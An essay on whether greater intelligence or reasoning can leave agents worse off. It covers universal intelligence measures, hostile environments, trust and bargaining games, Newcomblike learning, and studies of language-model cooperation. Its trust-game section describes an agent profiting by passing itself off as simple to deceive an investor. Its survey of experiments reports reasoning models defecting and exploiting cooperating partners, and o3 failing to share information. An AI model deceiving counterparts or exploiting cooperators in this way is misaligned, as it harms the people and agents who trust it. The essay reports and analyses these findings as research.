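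These results show that bad machines exist, but not that anyone would choose one by accident. Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to judge machines by how easily they could imitate one another, but this turned out to have no solution. We could require that a machine and a trusted reference machine can imitate each other using short programs, but we would still have to choose the reference machine. Averaging over all machines doesn't settle the matter either, because *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) finds that it leads back to the same class of priors.

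Alexander and Hutter offer their symmetry as one sensible requirement. An environment that punishes the agent for ever for acting would have a dual, with the same weight, that rewards it for ever for acting. This would remove the threat that keeps AIXI doing nothing. But a symmetric machine could still give most of its weight to the yes-or-no game with the trap in round 13 and that game's dual, and a learner would then score below an agent that ignored its rewards.

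The choice of machine has already affected a practical test. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) compares AI models with an ideal predictor defined on a small reference machine. The scores and most of the model rankings depend on that machine. The descriptions are only tens of bits long, so the extra bits needed to translate from one machine to another are not negligible.

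Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp whose average performance approaches the best achievable from its current situation, whichever reference machine it uses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. But Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp has to try actions it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Extra exploration is therefore the wrong remedy in an environment that punishes it. BayesExp can also meet its performance standard by falling into a trap, because even the best policy available to a trapped agent earns very little.

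### Environments that can consult the agent

The argument that an environment aimed at one agent must have a long program holds only if the environment has to contain a copy of the agent. The extended environments that Alexander and colleagues study receive the agent as an input, so a short program can simulate whichever agent is playing and withhold the reward if the agent does what the simulation does. The same program works against any agent, however complex.

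That environment wouldn't change any rankings among agents that don't randomise, because they would all get no reward. But other short programs reward agents differently. One of Alexander and colleagues' environments rewards an agent for acting as it would if it remembered only the last few rounds. An agent with a memory that short does this automatically, while one with a longer memory has to work out what it would do if it had forgotten the rest. Another environment rewards an agent for acting as if it learned at half its actual speed. A third rewards it for acting as if it remembered earlier rounds that never took place.

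Someone could program a version of Omega that runs each agent through a fixed set of simulated tests, then pays only those that score below a certain mark. The length of this program doesn't depend on the agent's complexity. Because this Omega only simulates agents and doesn't read their code, it couldn't distinguish two agents with the same policy, but it could penalise every policy that does well in its tests.

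Each of these environments also has a friendly counterpart that is about as short. Omega could pay only agents that scored above the mark. The memory environment could punish agents for acting as if they had forgotten the earlier rounds. An agent with a short memory would lose every time, because it can't act otherwise. An agent that understood its own behaviour well enough could do well in both versions. For this reason, Alexander and colleagues present their extended version of Υ as a measure of how well an agent can reflect on itself.

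One modification can improve an agent's score without changing anything the agent actually does. The modified agent checks whether it would have taken every action in its history, and if not, it repeats one fixed action forever. The check never fails in reality, because an agent's real history contains only actions it took, but it does fail in simulations. When the environment that rewards agents for ignoring rewards reruns the history with the rewards removed, the history sooner or later includes an action the agent would not have taken. The simulated agent then repeats its fixed action, so the environment rewards the real agent for taking that same action, which is easy to learn. In experiments, this change seemed to help some standard learning algorithms.

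Hostile environments have much shorter descriptions as extended environments than as ordinary ones, and extended environments can also reward agents for what they would do in situations that can't arise. The framework can represent Newcomb's problem, and Alexander and colleagues say that one-boxing is then clearly the optimal strategy. Defenders of causal decision theory would reply that scoring agents by their results assumes the point in dispute. Anyone who thinks hostile environments get little weight has to specify both the kind of environment and the reference machine.

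### Weighting by realistic tasks

Linch wanted environments to reflect questions that are likely to come up in the real world, and some recent work moves in this direction. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, still uses Υ as the theoretical basis for its account of superintelligence but doesn't apply it literally. Its working definitions compare AI with people. Artificial general intelligence means roughly the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means outperforming large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks of human interest.

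They suggest that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could restrict it to tasks of "current and future human interest". A strict limit would give all other tasks zero weight, while a softer one would only reduce their weight. They warn that a strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal. A specialised system may beat AIXI on a fixed set of benchmarks, and they expect AIXI to overtake it only as the set becomes broader. Leike and Hutter's results add a condition, because AIXI's performance also depends on its reference machine.

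A list of tasks can be seen as a choice of reference machine. Alexander and Hutter note that Υ would measure chess ability if we chose a machine on which chess environments had the shortest programs. They suggest that this flexibility may be an advantage, because there are many kinds of intelligence. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites similar earlier work by Sunehag and Hutter, who looked for machines that make useful programs short. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes instead that everyone agree on one minimal machine as a "Schelling point", a choice people can coordinate on. Other knowledge would be a separate input, so that its influence is explicit.

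*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) uses a language model as the reference machine. In its test, AI systems continue sequences. Each sequence's difficulty is the lowest score among the hints found that let the reference model continue it. A hint's score is a number of bits, which is higher the less probable its wording is according to the model, plus a penalty for the number of steps the model takes. "The kings and queens of England" therefore has a low score, although a minimal computer would need a long program to print the list. With Qwen3-14B as the reference model, 51 of the 151 sequences passed every check. The twelve AI systems tested succeeded less often on harder sequences, with a rank correlation of −0.79.

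The choice of reference machine still affected the results. A smaller model from the same family could certify only 32 sequences, and it tended to rate them as harder. Hernández-Orallo also acknowledges that the test is in English and mainly reflects Western culture.

This test excludes anti-inductive worlds by design. It rejects a sequence if two descriptions of similar complexity lead to different continuations. For example, "a, b, b, c, c" could continue with another c, if each letter appears one more time than the last, or with d, if every letter after a appears twice. But a description that follows the pattern so far and then makes an exception for the next term isn't grounds for rejecting a sequence. An agent that expected patterns to break would always be wrong. The sequences also don't react to the agent, so the test can't include an Omega.

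Giving hostile environments no weight is sensible for many purposes, since people usually want to know whether a system can find patterns that continue. But we can't use such a test to learn how common hostile environments are. Legg and Hutter criticise the Turing Ratio, a proposal by Masum and colleagues to measure intelligence by performance on a broad range of tasks. They say it leaves unsolved the central problem of what the tasks should be and how broad, important and relevant each one is. They also object that W. D. Smith's proposed test, in which researchers would contribute problems to a common pool, doesn't specify what the problems should be. If the contributors thought only of problems that reward ability, the pool would contain no hostile environments.

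If the measure is weighted by realistic tasks, the share of the weight that goes to hostile environments depends on what the world is like and can't be worked out from program lengths. In a set of 100 equally important tasks, the simpler agent from the start of this section would score higher overall only if at least 24 were hostile. If its rival were only 0.03 better at ordinary tasks, three hostile tasks would be enough.

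## Real situations where less capable agents do better

In the comments on *AGI safety from first principles*, Linch found Omega less interesting than the case of an agent that earns trust by proving that it is less capable. This case requires only other people who adjust their behaviour to what they expect of the agent, not an all-knowing being like Omega.

### The trust game

Economists study trust with a game that *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) traces to Berg and colleagues in 1995. In the version described in *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), an investor starts with $10 and can send any part of it to a trustee. The trustee receives three times that amount and decides how much to give back. Suppose the investor sends all or nothing and cares only about money. Three trustees then do as follows:

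- A simple agent always returns half. The investor sends $10, which becomes $30, and each ends up with $15.
- A calculating agent is known to keep everything. The investor sends nothing, so this trustee gets $0.
- Another calculating agent also keeps everything, but can pass for the simple one. The investor sends the $10, and this trustee gets $30.

The simple agent earns $15 more than the first calculating agent because the investor can see the calculating agent's policy. A trustee that could calculate and was known to return half anyway would also keep $15, so the ability to calculate does not itself lose money. The second calculating agent has the same policy as the first but earns the most, because the investor can't see that policy. Linch described an agent able to fake simplicity as "smarter again on both definitions" of intelligence.

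In the version of the game most like Omega's fine, the investor can't see policies and has to use ability as a clue, so capability itself can be penalised. Sending the money is worthwhile when the chance of getting $15 back is above two-thirds. Suppose 90% of simple agents return half, but only 40% of clever ones do. The investor will then trust simple agents and refuse clever ones, including those that would have returned half. Two agents with the same policy get different payoffs, as they do with the predictor that looks at eye colour.

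Unlike Omega's victims, a clever agent may be able to avoid the penalty by signing a binding contract to return $11. The investor then gains $1 and the agent keeps $19, which is more than the simple agent gets. Pretending to be simple is less dependable, because investors should stop trusting any agent that seems simple once more than a third of them are fakes. If the game is repeated, a fake that is found out after one round has $30, while an agent that really returns half has $45 after three.

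### Giving up options and information

The calculating trustee would be better off if it were unable to keep the money. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) made this kind of disadvantage central to the study of bargaining. In one example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that $16,000 is the limit. Just saying so wouldn't convince the seller, so the buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that they won't pay more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would then cost $22,000 in total, which is more than the buyer is willing to pay. A seller who knows about the bet, and would rather have $16,000 than no sale, has to accept.

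The buyer gains by removing an option. Someone too simple to haggle might have got the same price without a bet, but it takes some skill to see that the bet would help and to arrange it. The bet is useless if the seller doesn't hear about it, and it backfires if the seller has already made a similar commitment to a higher price.

Knowing more can also be a disadvantage if other people react to the fact that an agent has the information. When nobody else is involved, free information can't lower the expected payoff of an agent that uses it properly, because the agent could always ignore it. An example adapted from the economist George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of the used-car market shows how knowing more can hurt. Suppose a car is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one is worth $8,000 to its owner and $10,000 to a buyer, and a bad one is worth nothing to either.

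If neither the owner nor the buyer knows whether the car is good or bad, it is worth $4,000 on average to the owner and $5,000 to the buyer. If they trade at $4,500, each gains $500 on average. Now suppose the buyer knows that the owner has had the car inspected, but doesn't know the result. The buyer won't pay more than $5,000 for a car that might be bad, and the owner wouldn't sell a good one for that. Any car on offer at such a price must be bad, so the buyer offers nothing. The owner's average falls back to $4,000, which is $500 less than they would have had without the inspection.

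As in the trust game, secrecy reverses the result. An owner who had the car inspected without the buyer knowing would keep a good car and sell a bad one for $4,500, for an average of $6,250. It also helps if the owner can show the buyer the inspection report and sell a good car for $9,000, which brings the average back to $4,500.

### Targets and rocks

A participant in an online discussion of fair decision problems remarked that in some games, going beyond a certain level of rationality gives other players a reason to "take you out". A three-way duel shows how this can happen. The duellists hit their targets 90%, 60% and 30% of the time. All three fire at once, each at the more dangerous of the other two. Two people aim at the best shot, who survives the first round with a probability of 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%. Only the best shot aims at the second-best, who survives 10% of the time. Nobody aims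 at the worst shot, who is certain to survive the round.

Here too, the danger comes from being known as a good shot. A duellist who hits 90% of the time would also be safe in the first round if the others believed they were a hopeless shot. Skill still matters once someone is shooting at you, or if only two duellists are left.

The ultimatum game is a less violent example. One player demands a share of $10. If the other accepts, they divide the money that way, and otherwise both get nothing. If a demand for $9 is written on a rock, the responder may as well accept the remaining $1, because it can't influence a rock. But a reasoning player would demand $9 because it expects the responder to give in, and a responder known to refuse such demands would discourage people from making them. So a responder might concede to a rock but refuse the same demand from a reasoner. The rock then gets $9,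 while a reasoner has to settle for an even split.

A participant in another online discussion argued that sending a rock in your place to exploit this wouldn't work, because the responder would treat a rock that somebody had sent differently from one that was just lying there. The responder could accept a sent rock's demand at random, just rarely enough to make sending rocks unprofitable. If it accepted 55% of the time, the sender would average $4.95, slightly less than the $5 from an even split. To discourage such tactics, the responder would have to settle for an average of only $0.55 in those games. Rocks also do badly against each other, since two demands for $9 leave both sides with nothing.

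The participants disagreed about whether this problem is fair. It fails the swap test, because a natural rock and a reasoner make the same demand and get different amounts. This happens because the responder is sophisticated enough to care where a demand came from. A responder that accepted any positive amount would treat them alike. So an agent that reasons about other agents' reasons can become an unfair environment for them, much as Omega is.

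### Patterns that vanish when people use them

An agent can also do badly because others have learned its habits. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins $1 from the other player if the coins match and pays $1 if they don't. A player who always shows heads loses every round to a matcher who predicts it, and is down $100 after 100 rounds. A player who follows a long and ingenious sequence loses just as much if the matcher can work it out. A player who tosses the coin breaks even on average, whatever strategy the matcher uses.

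Tossing a coin takes no intelligence, but intelligent players can do it too. They can also stop when they meet a predictable opponent, whereas someone who always tosses the coin breaks even against everyone.

Anti-induction doesn't help in this game. Suppose an inductor expects the matcher to show whichever side it has shown more often, and so shows the other side. An anti-inductor expects the less frequent side and shows the more frequent one. Both follow a fixed rule, so a matcher who knows the rule beats either of them every time.

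Financial markets also tend to destroy patterns that people exploit. Suppose a share rises from $100 to $101 every Friday. Traders who notice this will buy on Thursday, which pushes up Thursday's price until the remaining rise on Friday no longer covers the cost of trading. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) examined 97 variables that researchers had found to predict share returns, and found that trading on them earned 58% less after publication than in the original data. Traders probably didn't cause all of that drop. Returns were already 26% lower between the end of the original data and publication, which suggests that some of the patterns were partly luck.

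People sometimes call markets anti-inductive because patterns fade once traders exploit them, but a pattern that fades doesn't reward betting on its reverse. Once traders have removed the Friday rise, an anti-inductor would bet on the share falling on Fridays, and would gain nothing while paying trading costs. If the share did start to fall every Friday, traders would exploit that pattern and remove it too. In the anti-inductive coin game, by contrast, tails has an 80% chance after three heads no matter how many people bet on it. Induction also remains useful in markets, since past experience is our reason for expecting well-known trading patterns to fade. And most patterns, such as the sun rising each morning, don't change when people rely on them.

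### Learning when others know the policy

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues give a general model of situations where others respond to an agent's policy. Their "Newcomblike decision process" has states, actions and rewards, like standard reinforcement learning models, but what happens next can also depend directly on the agent's probability of choosing each action.

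Bell and colleagues' main example is a driverless car. Suppose a company tests the car by having it choose at random each day between careful and more aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which mode it is in, so they behave the same way around it. Careful days have fewer accidents, which outweighs the longer journeys, so the company makes all its cars careful. Once the cars are common, people learn that they rarely take risks and start cutting in front of them. Journeys take much longer than in the test, and some of the safety benefit disappears. Bell and colleagues cite reports of people bullying timid driverless cars like this.

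The test went wrong because it measured the effect of careful driving on a given day, while other drivers' expectations stayed the same. Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem shows how large the difference can be. We can read its two actions as holding your ground and giving way. If the car holds its ground with probability *p*, and other drivers know this, the expected rewards are:

- Holding its ground: 10*p*
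- Giving way: 5 + 10*p*
- Average for the whole policy: *p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*) × (5 + 10*p*) = 5 + 5*p*

On any given occasion, giving way earns 5 more than not giving way, whatever *p* is. Yet a car that always gives way averages 5, and one that never does averages 10. A learner that compares the rewards of individual actions will tend to give way, while a car that can't learn and has a fixed rule never to give way will earn twice as much. More sophisticated learning could solve this. Bell and colleagues cite work on agents that estimate the value of whole policies instead of single actions, which usually end up with the best policy they considered.

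A learner that estimates the value of each action and keeps exploring can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, one that takes only the best available actions given that policy. It therefore can't settle on one-boxing. At least one ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions change smoothly with the policy.

A decision problem may have several ratifiable policies, and some can be poor. Suppose an agent has to coordinate with someone who uses the same policy. If both choose A, each gets 2, and if both choose B, each gets 1. Otherwise they get nothing. Always choosing B is ratifiable because neither gains by switching to A alone, so an agent could get stuck choosing B and receive half the possible reward.

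Exploring less can make better policies possible. If the agent stops trying some actions, the theorem requires only that the actions it still takes are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action, such as one-boxing, meets this requirement. An agent that never tries taking both boxes doesn't discover the extra reward that would lead it to abandon the better policy.

Some agents never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, an agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death predicts the agent's policy and goes to the city where it expects to find the agent. Surviving is worth 10 and dying is worth 0. An agent that always picks the same city gets 0, while one that picks either city with equal probability averages 5. One common type of learner nearly always takes the action that currently looks best and only occasionally tries others. It therefore can't settle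 on an equal mix of the two cities, which is the only ratifiable policy.

Bell and colleagues also ran a version in which dying in Aleppo is worth 5, so the best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. Their "softmax" agent, which chooses better-looking actions more often and becomes less random over time, reliably found this policy if its randomness fell slowly enough. But they constructed a three-action problem and proved that such an agent almost never settles in it, because whenever the agent gets close to the only ratifiable policy, what it learns pushes it away again.

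In another experiment, an agent played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same policy. A win was worth 1 and a loss −10. In five runs, a learner that mostly took the best-looking action kept swinging from one action to another, and each swing lasted longer than the one before. Bell and colleagues believe that agents of this kind can't settle in this game, but they haven't proved it.

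These are small problems and basic learning algorithms. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows how they play, some such algorithms do find the best policy, which is to choose all three actions equally often. Bell and colleagues also expect most real situations to be only partly Newcomblike. For example, most of what happens around a driverless car depends on what the car does, not on its reputation.

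### Language models that reason their way out of cooperating

Many recent language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which makes them better at mathematics and programming. Researchers can therefore use them to test whether more reasoning can leave an agent worse off when it interacts with other agents.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) reports how models play economic games. In its public goods game, each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them or contributes them to a common pot, which is doubled and shared equally. A contributor gets back only 50 of their own 100 points, so each player does better by keeping them. But if everyone contributes, each ends up with 200. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials, but in only about a third of trials when it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first.

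They then compared four pairs of models, each with an ordinary model and a reasoning model from the same company. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 trials.

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
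| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

The effect has the same direction in every row, but its size varies greatly. Claude hardly changed, and DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated to begin with.

Li and Shirado also ran the public goods game for ten rounds. Groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its points while GPT-4o contributed. So reasoning helped a player earn more than others in its group, but groups with more reasoning players earned less. Li and Shirado didn't tell the models in advance that the game would be repeated, which made the value of cooperating harder to infer. All the games were in English.

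A longer game gave a similar but less consistent result. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds and could join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other. The ordinary model Llama 3.3 70B contributed an average of 18.7 out of 20 tokens a round, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. But o3-mini, another reasoning model, contributed more when set to reason harder, with 9.3 tokens at the low setting and 12.6 at the high one, although its average payoff fell from 43.7 to 37.0.

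Newer models complicate the contrast between reasoning and non-reasoning models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. In games played once, all the recent models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated. The instructions may explain part of the difference from the earlier results, because Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points, whereas Li and Shirado gave no goal. Tewolde and colleagues also speculate that companies now train even their non-reasoning models on text written by reasoning models.

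One game that Tewolde and colleagues used is a version of the trust game in which both players choose at the same time. The trustee earns more by keeping the money, whatever the investor does. An investor who works this out doesn't invest, and each player gets 4 points instead of the 10 they could have had. Tewolde and colleagues then tried several ways of making cooperation worthwhile across four games. On a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates, the average result was 0.07 for single games and 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly. It rose to 0.70 when players could hand their decision to a mediator with a published plan, and to 0.80 when they could agree on binding payments to each other.

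More capable models gained the most from these arrangements. With mediators, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning scored 0.87 and GPT-4o scored 0.24. This fits the trust game with a contract, where a clever trustee that can bind itself does better than a simple one. Capable players do badly in these games when they can't make a believable promise.

More memory, like more reasoning, can make agents do worse. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran games of up to 500 rounds with seven openly available models and varied how many past rounds each could see. Cooperation fell as the visible history grew in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed at 95% or more in the other ten. In the trust game, Gemma 3 12B cooperated 51% of the time when it could see two rounds and under 10% when it could see 80, and its reward fell from 8.59 to 5.19. But most models cooperated little when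 they could see no history, so a short memory was better than none or a long one.

Liu and colleagues traced the decline to the record of past rounds shown to the models. When they replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented records of cooperation, most of the cooperation came back. Removing the written reasoning often increased cooperation too. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated without reasoning but only 7% of the time with it. The researchers also trained a small model on reasoning about future rounds, after which it cooperated almost all the time in three of the four games. This doesn't prove that reasoning about future rounds helped, because 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation and the model may simply have learned to cooperate.

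In these games, cooperating lowers the player's own payoff. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested cooperation without that penalty. Ten copies of a model had to complete tasks using information that other copies held, and were told to maximise the group's total revenue. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of what perfect cooperation would have produced, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. When the researchers made the system answer every request automatically, o3 reached 95%, so it was able to do the tasks but often failed to share. However, the best performer was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model, at 79%. Across all eight models, general ability had almost no correlation with results, but eight models are too few to detect a modest relationship in either direction.

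More reasoning can also lead to cooperation. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told Gemini models how similar the other player in a prisoner's dilemma was to them. At the highest reasoning setting, Gemini switched sharply from defecting to cooperating when the similarity passed 50%. This matches a simple calculation if cooperating loses a player 1 point and gives the other player 2. If there is a probability *s* that the other player will make the same choice because they think alike, cooperating brings an expected gain of 2*s* points for a loss of 1, so it is worthwhile when *s* is above one half. A causal decision theorist would object that one player's choice doesn't affect the other's, as in Newcomb's problem. But two players who reason as Gemini did, and know they are alike, will each earn more points than two who always defect.

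### When longer reasoning gives worse answers

Reasoning can also do harm when no other agent is involved. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models become less accurate as they reason for longer. In one task, the model is told that it has an apple and an orange, given irrelevant mathematics, and asked how many fruits it has. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer. With five distractions and no set reasoning length, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30%. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was much more stable.

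In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study predicted grades best, but when some models reasoned for longer, they gave more weight to sleep and stress and made worse predictions. Giving them a few examples of real students' habits and grades largely fixed this.

Gema and colleagues designed most of these tasks to bring out such failures, and found no similar decline on standard arithmetic tests. Results on their own tasks were mixed, and o3 sometimes improved with more reasoning. When models chose how long to reason, a long answer may have meant that the model was already confused. Gema and colleagues partly addressed this by also setting the amount of reasoning themselves, and some of the declines remained.

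On harder problems, extra reasoning seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, and only after many tokens (short pieces of text). *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models on 60 competition mathematics problems and controlled how many tokens each could use for reasoning. The better model's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. On easier problems, accuracy peaked much sooner. The paper also reports that beyond 8,000 tokens, the model changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. This is hard to reconcile with its accuracy figures, which are slightly higher at 16,000 tokens than at 8,000.

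The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds the same rise and fall in many other experiments. Some excess reasoning only wastes effort, and *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes this from reasoning that turns a right answer into a wrong one.

These tasks don't penalise intelligence itself, because the correct answer stays the same however long the model reasons. A model that reasoned better, or stopped at the right time, would do no worse. The tasks are examples of what Ngo called a valley of bad thinking, and better training can get a model out of one. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes a model for answering questions about sound whose accuracy fell sharply when it reasoned for longer. After the researchers rewarded the quality of its reasoning as well as its final answers,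 longer reasoning improved its accuracy, up to a peak of about 77%.

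## Whether invented problems should shape decision theories and agents

Trust games and driverless cars have something in common with the invented worlds, but Omega is hypothetical. Linch set those worlds aside as contrived. Whether that is a good reason to ignore a case depends on what the case is used to argue.

### Counterexample, idealisation or forecast

An invented case can be a counterexample to a general claim. Ngo used Omega this way when Linch asked whether a smarter agent could do worse. A single possible case, however rare, refutes the claim that a smarter agent never does worse. Anyone defending such a claim has to show that the case is incoherent or that the claim didn't cover it. Lewis did the first when he proved that no predictor could convincingly promise to reward whichever choice EDT counts as irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares instead limited their claim to fair problems.

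An invented case can also be an idealisation, which leaves out complications to show the effect of one factor. Rarity is no objection to an idealisation either, since nobody expects to meet the case exactly as described. An idealisation fails if its lesson no longer holds when the complications are added back. In the game with ten boxes, for example, the TDT agent's rival loses its advantage if Omega breaks ties at random, so we can learn little from the game about contests with no predictable rule for ties.

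Someone might instead use a case to forecast what an agent will face. Linch's objection is a good one here, because the forecast is wrong if such situations hardly ever occur. Even an accurate forecast may not matter if little is at stake. A designer who accepts worse results in ordinary problems to prepare for an invented one needs a forecast, not just a counterexample.

The post *coherent care* describes two views of decision theory that suit different uses. On the "design stance", the best decision procedure gives the best advice across the broadest variety of problems. On the "naturalist stance", decision theory is an account of agency, which we observe in the world, and we should judge it by how well it helps us understand decisions. A naturalist can therefore learn from an idealised problem that no agent will ever face, but a designer has to decide how much each problem counts, because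 no procedure does best in all of them.

### Frictionless pulleys

In an online discussion of Newcomb's problem, a sceptic objected that nobody could predict every player. The sceptic proposed stopping a stopwatch at the next click of a Geiger counter, then taking both boxes if the last digit was even and one box if it was odd. As far as physicists know, the exact time of a radioactive decay is unpredictable.

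Another participant replied that physics problems contain frictionless pulleys and perfect vacuums, which don't exist either. We solve the simple problem first and add the complications afterwards. On this view, "Omega" is shorthand for a problem with no complications except those stated. The rules can also cover the Geiger counter if Omega fills the opaque box with the same probability, *q*, that the agent takes only that box. The agent's expected payoff is then *q* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000. The player with the stopwatch gets $500,500 on average, and one who always takes only the opaque box gets $1,000,000.

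Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor is a good idealisation, just as a frictionless pulley is a good model of a well-oiled one. The evidential calculation still favours one-boxing when the predictor is imperfect. One-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000 if the predictor is 90% accurate, and $600,000 and $401,000 if it is 60% accurate. The causal argument for two-boxing also still applies, since taking both boxes adds $1,000 at any level of accuracy. The problem therefore isolates a disagreement about whether to count correlations that the choice doesn't cause, and this disagreement doesn't depend on perfect prediction.

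The idealisation fits software even more closely. Suppose Omega asks you to write a program to play for you, and reads it before filling the boxes. You would write a program that takes one box. The participant who defended the pulleys argued that an agent that is itself a program should want to be that kind of program. A causal decision theorist would agree that you should write the one-boxing program, but not that the agent should want to be one.

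The pulley defence works less well for the Omega that penalises smartness. The penalty does survive some errors in Omega's test. If Omega fines 60% of smart players and 40% of the others $200 each, smart players still lose $40 more on average. But other complications can remove the penalty. In the trust game, investors avoid clever trustees because of how they expect those trustees to act, so a clever trustee can reassure them with a contract. Agents may also be able to hide their ability or refuse to play.

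Newcomb's problem also leaves the agent with a choice to get right or wrong. A player whom Omega has already fined can't do anything about the fine, so that case offers little guidance on how to choose, though it is still a good counterexample to the claim that being smarter never hurts.

### Omega and No-mega

Another reason to ignore invented beings is that every Omega could have an opposite, so their effects might cancel out. Vladimir Nesov's post *Counterfactual Mugging* and its comments provide a test of this argument.

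In Nesov's problem, Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The agent first hears about the game when Omega appears, says the coin landed tails and asks for the money. They will never meet again.

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, the agent knows that paying will only lose it $100. UDT still recommends paying, because that was the better policy before the toss.

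A commenter called Caspian then introduced No-mega, who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose the agent is about to open a magic box that contains No-mega with probability *p* and otherwise contains Omega. The two policies are worth:

- Paying: (1 − *p*) × $4,950
- Refusing: *p* × $10,000

They are equal when *p* is 4,950/14,950, or about 33.1%. Paying is better only if No-mega is less likely than that.

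If the two beings are equally likely, they don't cancel out, because refusing is worth $5,000 and paying is worth $2,475. No-mega rewards refusers every time, while Omega rewards payers only half the time. To cancel Omega exactly at equal odds, No-mega would have to give $4,950. Another commenter added a third being, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid Omega. If this being is as likely as No-mega, those two cancel out and Omega makes paying the better policy. Imagining opposing beings doesn't settle whether to pay until someone specifies how likely each one is and how much it gives.

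Nesov's defenders replied that Omega has appeared in the problem, so the agent can be almost certain that Omega exists, while No-mega remains very unlikely. But the agent has also learned that the coin landed tails. It should refuse if it takes both facts into account, and the answer depends on *p* if it takes neither into account. Anyone who defends paying in this way has to explain why the agent should use what it has learned about Omega but not about the coin.

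Caspian didn't expect to meet either being, but couldn't rule out fallible human versions of both. In one commenter's example, a company is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two are left. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and Bob asks you for $100. Several people thought they should pay. Others pointed out that Bob, unlike Omega, is a friend who may do you another favour. To match Nesov's problem, Bob would also have to give you a winning ticket only if you would have paid for a losing one. Still, it is easier to think of people who reward those who honour such debts than of people who reward those who don't.

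### The problems agents will face

Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, thinks it matters more which problems we and our agents will actually face than which ones are fair. The best decision theory would make the best trade-offs across the problems we and our agents will face.

Suppose an agent meets two kinds of Newcomb predictor. One kind simulates the agent perfectly, and the other judges by eye colour. With the simulator, one-boxers get $999,000 more than two-boxers. With the eye-colour predictor, they get $1,000 less than two-boxers with the same eye colour. If the agent must treat all predictors alike, one-boxing has the higher average payoff when more than one predictor in a thousand is a simulator. Knowing the proportions wouldn't settle the dispute with defenders of CDT, who deny that the extra $999,000 shows that one-boxers choose well.

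Nobody knows yet what mixture of problems future agents will face. Dai concludes that we shouldn't fix a formal decision theory now to govern all later decisions. We should make sure that we and our agents can keep reasoning about decision theory, because we may understand it better later.

Another participant in these discussions proposed that an agent first identify the kind of problem it faces and then apply whichever decision theory suits it. Such an agent would take one box if the predictor is a simulator and both if it is an eye-colour predictor. But mistaking a simulator for an eye-colour predictor costs $999,000, while the opposite mistake costs $1,000, so the agent should take both boxes only when it is at least 99.9% sure that the predictor isn't a simulator.

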